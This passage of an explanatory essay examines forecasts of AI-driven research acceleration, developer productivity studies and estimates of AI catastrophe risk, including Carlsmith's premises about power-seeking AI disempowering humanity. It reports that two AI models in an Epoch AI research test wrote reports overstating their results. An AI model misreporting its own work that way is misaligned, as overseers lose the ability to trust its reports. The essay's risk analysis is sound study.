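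The model has only eight inputs, so it was easy to see which ones matter. Two of them substantially changed the predicted date of 99% automation: β and how much more efficient AI has to become to automate each further share of the work. Kwa found that the date fell after 2036 only if both were unfavourable. He wanted to test the model on earlier years, but AI did so little of the research before 2025 that he had almost nothing to test it against.

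### How much faster AI makes programmers

The loop can't start until AI adds a lot of research labour, and coding is where it has added most so far. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Fortune reported that the result surprised both the developers and the researchers. On average the developers believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

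METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task times by 18% for the first group and 4% for the second. Both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, particularly since METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, and between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing developers and tasks with assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimates a speedup of about 20%.

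People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Both answers can be accurate, because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an attractive but unnecessary dashboard. METR was able to inspect the output of two respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more, and was confident that both had overstated them. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

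METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined seven METR employees' sessions with a coding agent and found that they finished the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. The author treats this as a loose upper limit on their real productivity gain, because people choose to give AI the tasks it is good at.

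The gap between measured and perceived speedups changes forecasts. Kokotajlo's pocket calculation started from an uplift of 2 and reached automated coding in 21 months. It takes 32 months if it starts from the measured 18% cut in task times, which is an uplift of 1.22, and 16 months if it starts from the survey's threefold speedup. The best measurement and the typical impression therefore give forecasts 16 months apart, and people's impressions have already been wrong about whether AI sped up their work or slowed it down. But the measurement is older and probably too low, so a forecaster has some reason to start above it.

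These studies estimate how much labour AI adds today. None of them measures λ/β, the ratio that determines what happens once AI does nearly all of the work.

### AI research by AI in 2026

More direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that AI hadn't significantly sped up its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI ability had kept rising at a steady rate. One new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the other 12% took no human time and AI saved nothing on the rest, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.14 times. The true figure should be higher, since AI presumably saved time on many of the changes people worked on.

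The following month, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark and the October report could both be true, though they seem to conflict and the head of a company has reasons to talk up its technology. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to keep improving at a steady rate, and AI may be supplying that effort. According to the equation, the index would rise steadily while AI did more of the work if the extra labour roughly cancelled the extra difficulty. The index would also rise steadily if AI's help were still too small to matter, so it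 isn't enough on its own to determine the ratio.

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a narrower test, asking two AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results, much as the developers in METR's trial overestimated AI's help. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

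The test is good evidence that those two models couldn't replace researchers at finding new methods, and that the loop had not closed. It doesn't show that the loop would be weak once closed, because neither λ nor β can be measured from an AI that fails to do the research. A company could go from failure to success within a model generation or two.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to estimate the ratio itself. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computation and compare how much each group improves the software. If the groups with little computation did nearly as well, limits on experiments would matter less than the bottleneck calculations assume. Other experiments could test how much progress comes from better data, or whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. Few organisations have enough chips for that last test,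 which requires a run at the largest scale. One commenter doubted that such experiments would add much to existing research and preferred to study what still stops AI from doing particular research tasks.

A modeller who sets λ/β at 1.2 and a critic who prefers 0.8 are both within the range of current estimates. The critic's intuition about bottlenecks is a reasonable basis for choosing the lower number, but no measurement yet supports 0.8 over 1.2.

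## Estimates of catastrophe and of the value of preventing it

A company could one day measure how much AI research speeds up further AI research, but no outcome will show whether the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5% or 50%, because a catastrophe could happen or not happen under either figure. Estimates of the value of preventing a catastrophe are even harder to test, since they also depend on how many people might live in the future. Readers can still check how much an estimate changes when an input changes, and what else they would have to believe to reject it.

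### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the case for worrying about AI into six premises about what happens by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy | 65% |
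| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power in this way and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

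The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is 5.1%. If each of the first five is ten points higher, the product is 12%, and if each is ten points lower, it is 1.8%. The high result is almost seven times the low one, yet few people can tell whether they are 40% or 50% confident. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind.

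Carlsmith's intuition conflicted with the argument. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future were generally wrong. He also knew that most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts when he chose the six numbers, so a reader who lowers the 5% for the same reasons would be counting them twice.

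His estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022, and in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. A reader who now regards the first two premises as settled and keeps his probabilities for the other four gets 9.9%. But those four probabilities may need to change too, because AI that arrives decades before 2070 leaves less time to learn how to make it safe.

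Treating the uncertainty differently can make the estimate much lower. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and gives a best estimate of 1.6%. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%. The geometric mean of those two figures, one way of describing a typical case, is about 1.4%. But the person's probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 10%, and they should use that figure to decide how much insurance to buy. Bates's approach is informative about what kind of world people probably live in, but it isn't a reason to act as if the risk were 1.6%.

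### Does splitting a claim into stages lower the answer?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of at most 1 in 64. Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had survived four of the stages by late March 2016. At that point Silver's method implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

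Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and the article *multiple stage fallacy* describes three errors behind it. Each later probability should be conditional on the earlier stages having happened, but people find it hard to imagine how much that would change their minds. People also forget that other routes may lead to the same result. And because they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, anyone can make almost any claim look unlikely by adding stages.

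The first error can be large. Suppose a plan has five stages, and there is an even chance that the planner is competent. A competent planner passes each stage 90% of the time and an incompetent one 10% of the time. Before the plan starts, each stage has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying these five chances gives 3%. The true chance of passing all five is about 30%, because a planner who passes the first stage is probably competent. The correct probabilities to multiply are the chances of passing each stage after passing all the earlier ones, which are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%.

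Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, an argument with n steps will tend towards a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Carlsmith's three-step version, in an appendix, also gave about 5%, from probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The agreement offers little reassurance, because he had deliberately made the two versions consistent.

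Soares gave the three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly assigned numbers to all six steps, he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that even he was making the mistake he had described. But splitting the argument had a small effect compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's, most of which comes from their different beliefs about AI.

He also applied the method to survival instead of catastrophe. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and take the danger seriously. Someone might modestly give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. The same cautious-looking numbers therefore produce a low risk if catastrophe requires every condition to hold, and a high risk if survival does.

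Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many parts. The claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them deserves a very low probability, and splitting it up helps to show why. He thought the skill was in working out how many separate things an argument depends on. In his view the AI argument depended on at least two or three, and he doubted that survival required all three of the conditions Soares had listed. He accepted that his premises missed some routes to catastrophe, but didn't think they accounted for anywhere near half of the total probability. Even if they had, his original estimate would have been only about 10%.

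The same dispute returned after Yudkowsky and Soares published a book arguing that superhuman AI built with present methods will kill everyone. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied with a list of five things that might prevent this, including AI turning out safe by default (70%) and a near miss leading people to shut it down (60%). The chance of all five failing came to 2.6%. The blogger said that each probability already assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, and pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying enough.

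Max Harms, a researcher at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replied that the assumption is easier to state than to follow through. For a year they know nothing about, someone might feel that a 99% chance of humanity surviving with superhuman AI is reasonable, but 99% each year gives only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Harms also noted that the five stages leave out people who use AI to cause a disaster on purpose. Bentham's Bulldog had put the chance of that at 8%, three times the figure from the stages.

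Harms also objects that the estimate counts efforts to prevent catastrophe. One of the five safeguards is that governments might ban dangerous AI. If the estimate is low because people will probably act, that is no reason for them not to act, just as a low forecast of flood deaths that assumes an evacuation doesn't make the evacuation unnecessary.

The objection gives a reason to distrust an estimate made by multiplying many middling guesses, but it doesn't show that the true figure is high. It also suggests a way to check such an estimate, by writing out the stages of the opposite outcome and seeing whether the two answers add up to 100%. Yudkowsky goes further and calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology", but a person who refuses to split the question into stages still has to answer it, and gives critics less to examine.

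### A hundred million lives for a millionth of a point

Multiplying by the number of future people produces much stranger results than multiplying probabilities. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people on it at any time. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, even if nobody leaves the planet. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁸, lives in expectation.

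A donor who paid $1 billion for this reduction would save lives at $10 each, but nearly all of the value comes from people who don't exist yet. If only the 8 billion people alive today counted, the same reduction would save 80 lives at $12.5 million each, slightly more than American agencies are willing to pay per life.

Many readers find it absurd that such a small change could matter more than saving a million people outright, and they tend to object to the moral premise that future lives count as much as present ones. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad accepts that kind of premise for the sake of argument and disputes the arithmetic.

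He first asks which risk is being reduced. If it is the risk over the whole billion years, the reduction is not small. A billion years is ten million centuries, so for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the average risk of extinction has to stay below about two in a million per century. Someone who puts the risk at 20% this century, and expects it to stay there, would have to make every later century about 100,000 times safer to achieve Bostrom's "mere" millionth of a percentage point.

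If the reduction applies only to this century, the later risks still matter, because people saved now may die out soon afterwards. When the risk is the same in every century, humanity can expect to last 1/r centuries, where r is the risk per century. With a billion lives in each, the value of cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is as follows:

| Risk in every later century | Expected future lives | Lives saved by the reduction |
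|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 billion | 50 |
| 1% | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 trillion | 100,000 |
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |

Changing one unstated assumption in Bostrom's calculation lowers the result by more than six orders of magnitude. Under the new assumption, if r is the risk of extinction per century, eliminating this century's risk adds r to the chance of survival. Survival is worth 1/r centuries of human life, so the gain is exactly one century whatever r is. Oddly, this means that people who think extinction is very likely in every century have no more reason to work on preventing it than people who think it is very unlikely.

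The usual reply is that the danger won't last. If humanity faces a 20% risk in each of the next ten centuries and almost none after that, Bostrom's reduction is still worth about 13 million lives. Some people expect that advanced AI, if it goes well, will bring about this safety, because it could guard against other threats. Thorstad thinks the case for such a drop in risk is weak. The estimated value of preventing a catastrophe this century depends mostly on a guess about the risk in later centuries, and no one has any record to base that guess on.

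Christian Tarsney makes a related point about predictability in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). Even if an action today improves humanity's chance of survival, a later event might cancel the effect, or might have produced the same outcome anyway. If such events happen at a rate of 0.1% a year, the effect lasts about 1,000 years on average, and an estimate that assumed a billion years is a million times too high. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space at a steady speed, so that the number of inhabited stars grows with the cube of time. The future is then so valuable that preventing extinction can again be worth far more than the alternatives. But this value is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the rate, so if the events are ten times rarer, it is 10,000 times larger.

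The two challenges show that Bostrom's 10⁸ is one value in a range from tens of lives to far beyond 10⁸, and that a reader who thought it absurd had a reason to doubt it that doesn't depend on ethics. Neither challenge establishes that the value of reducing extinction risk is low.

### Pascal's mugging and the cost of refusing

Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which someone accepts a small probability of an enormous prize and still doesn't want to act on it. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a huge reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but if he gives the promise even one chance in 10¹⁵ of being kept, the mugger can offer 10¹⁷ times what the wallet is worth, and handing it over then has the higher expected value. Pascal could object that more money would soon be of no use to him, so the mugger offers extra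 days of happy life instead.

Philosophers call a view fanatical if it prefers a tiny chance of a sufficiently better outcome to any good outcome that is certain. Maximizing expected value is fanatical when there is no limit on how valuable an outcome can be. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a $1 million grant with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would save 10,000 lives in expectation, fifty times as many as the same money saves through GiveWell's charities.

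Concern about AI doesn't have to be fanatical. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is higher than the risk most people run in a year of driving, and nobody considers wearing a seat belt fanatical. A single donor makes only a tiny difference to the risk, as does a single voter to a national election. The charge of fanaticism, or of Pascal's mugging, fits arguments that would still hold if the whole risk were one in a trillion.

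Refusing to be fanatical means turning down at least one trade that seems excellent. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems an excellent trade. Each later ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 99.9%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²² of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die at once.

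Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has one of three unwelcome features:

- It is reckless, and approves of ending up with the last ticket.
- It is timid, and at some point turns down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Most people want to be timid here. One of the two common ways to do this is to say that value levels off, so that beyond some number of good lives, more add almost nothing. Hayden Wilkinson objects in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that a person's choices would then depend on things they can't affect, because the value of another million good lives would depend on how many there have already been. A donor deciding between malaria nets and a long shot might first have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds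 this and similar consequences less plausible than fanaticism.

The other way is to ignore any probability below a threshold, such as one in a million. But the risk of dying on a short drive without a seat belt is about one in ten million, and someone who ignored it each time would never wear one. The driver could add all the trips together, but a thousand grants that each have a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction also add up to one in a million. The rule needs a principle for deciding which choices to group, and what it recommends depends on that principle.

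Beckstead and Thomas's proof shows that a person can keep the moral intuition against reckless bets only by giving up some other principle that seems just as obvious, which is the kind of adjustment that reflective equilibrium involves. The proof is not an argument for taking such bets, and Beckstead also argued for starting from common sense. Where there are grounds for disputing the probabilities, doing so requires giving up less. Someone who agrees with Thorstad about the later centuries, or who thinks that a claim's credibility falls faster than the claimed stakes rise, can reject Bostrom's conclusion without accepting any of the three features, but someone who has examined the inputs and believes them cannot.

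### Estimates that leave out the far future

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose growth equation appears in takeoff models, estimates how much to spend on AI risk without counting any benefit to future generations. According to the newspaper DT Next, he at first thought the question was "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". Jones compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI over the next decade at least that high, so he suggests similar spending could be worthwhile.

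American agencies value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones spreads that amount over two decades and finds that it would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. This assumes that the spending would remove the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the same reasoning would justify about 0.5% of GDP a year.

The case for spending heavily on prevention holds across a wide range of probability estimates. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate on AI risk put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. If all of that risk fell within the next two decades and money could remove it, Jones's arithmetic would justify spending about 0.6% of GDP a year, or roughly $180 billion in the United States. If the risk were spread evenly up to 2100, the justified amount would still be tens of billions a year. Anyone who finds even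 that too high has to argue that money can't reduce the risk by much, and how much spending reduces the risk is the input with the least evidence behind it.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, faced the same lack of evidence when it built a model in 2023 to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. Users choose the inputs, including the chance that a project to reduce risk does nothing and the chance that it backfires. Changes in these chances too small for any study to detect can decide whether a project saves or loses lives in expectation. Suppose a project has a 97% chance of no effect, a 2% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million and a 1% chance of raising it by the same amount. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 80 lives in expectation. If the chances of helping and backfiring are both 1.5%, it saves none, and if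 they are 1% and 2%, it causes 80 deaths.

A model that compares causes with such different evidence is open to Karnofsky's complaint that a modeller can reach almost any conclusion by choosing the speculative inputs. But donors who divide their money between malaria nets and AI safety are already making the comparison, and using a model requires them to state their assumptions. That is a good reason to build one, but not to give all the money to the project it ranks highest.

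### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, which they describe as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". A forecaster can base a probability on the frequency of similar events, as insurers do, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. The two computer scientists think that neither is available for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements written as percentages. They also think that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a stranger's hunch does not meet that standard.

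A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimates of rare events. Suppose two forecasters each list 100 unrelated disasters and give every one a 1% chance, but the true chance is 1% for each disaster on the first list and 0.1% for each on the second. Most likely, nothing on the second list will happen, but there is also more than a one-in-three chance that nothing on the first list will. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten for a whole career without anyone noticing.

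Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that putting probabilities on such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. She discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus. Carlsmith's report gives the more basic answer that people's actions express "bets" about the future whether or not they make explicit forecasts.

Suppose a safety rule would cost Americans $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 340 million of them. At $10 million a life, the rule is worth its cost if the risk is above about 3 in 100,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the rule wouldn't work. If the government doesn't state a probability, it is still making one of these assumptions, but the assumption is harder to criticise.

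This reply is right about what a decision implies, but it doesn't make the numbers more reliable. A government can also reject a rule for reasons unrelated to the odds, such as a limit on its own powers. Narayanan and Kapoor propose preferring policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, but that is also a judgement about probabilities, and it is no easier to verify than the ones they reject.

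Some decisions depend more than others on the estimated probability of catastrophe. The $10 billion rule passes at both Carlsmith's 5% and the sceptics' 0.12%, so officials could adopt it without settling who is right, provided that they agree it would work. The decision whether to build very powerful AI at all depends more on the estimate. In slides that summarise his research, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. If the benefit of extra income falls slowly as people get richer, the acceptable risk is as high as 33%. If it falls faster, as many economists assume, the acceptable risk is 2% or less. That limit rises to about 25% if AI would also halve the death rate from other causes, since people who would otherwise die of cancer have less to lose. Carlsmith's original 5% is below the 33% and 25% limits but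 above the 2% limit.
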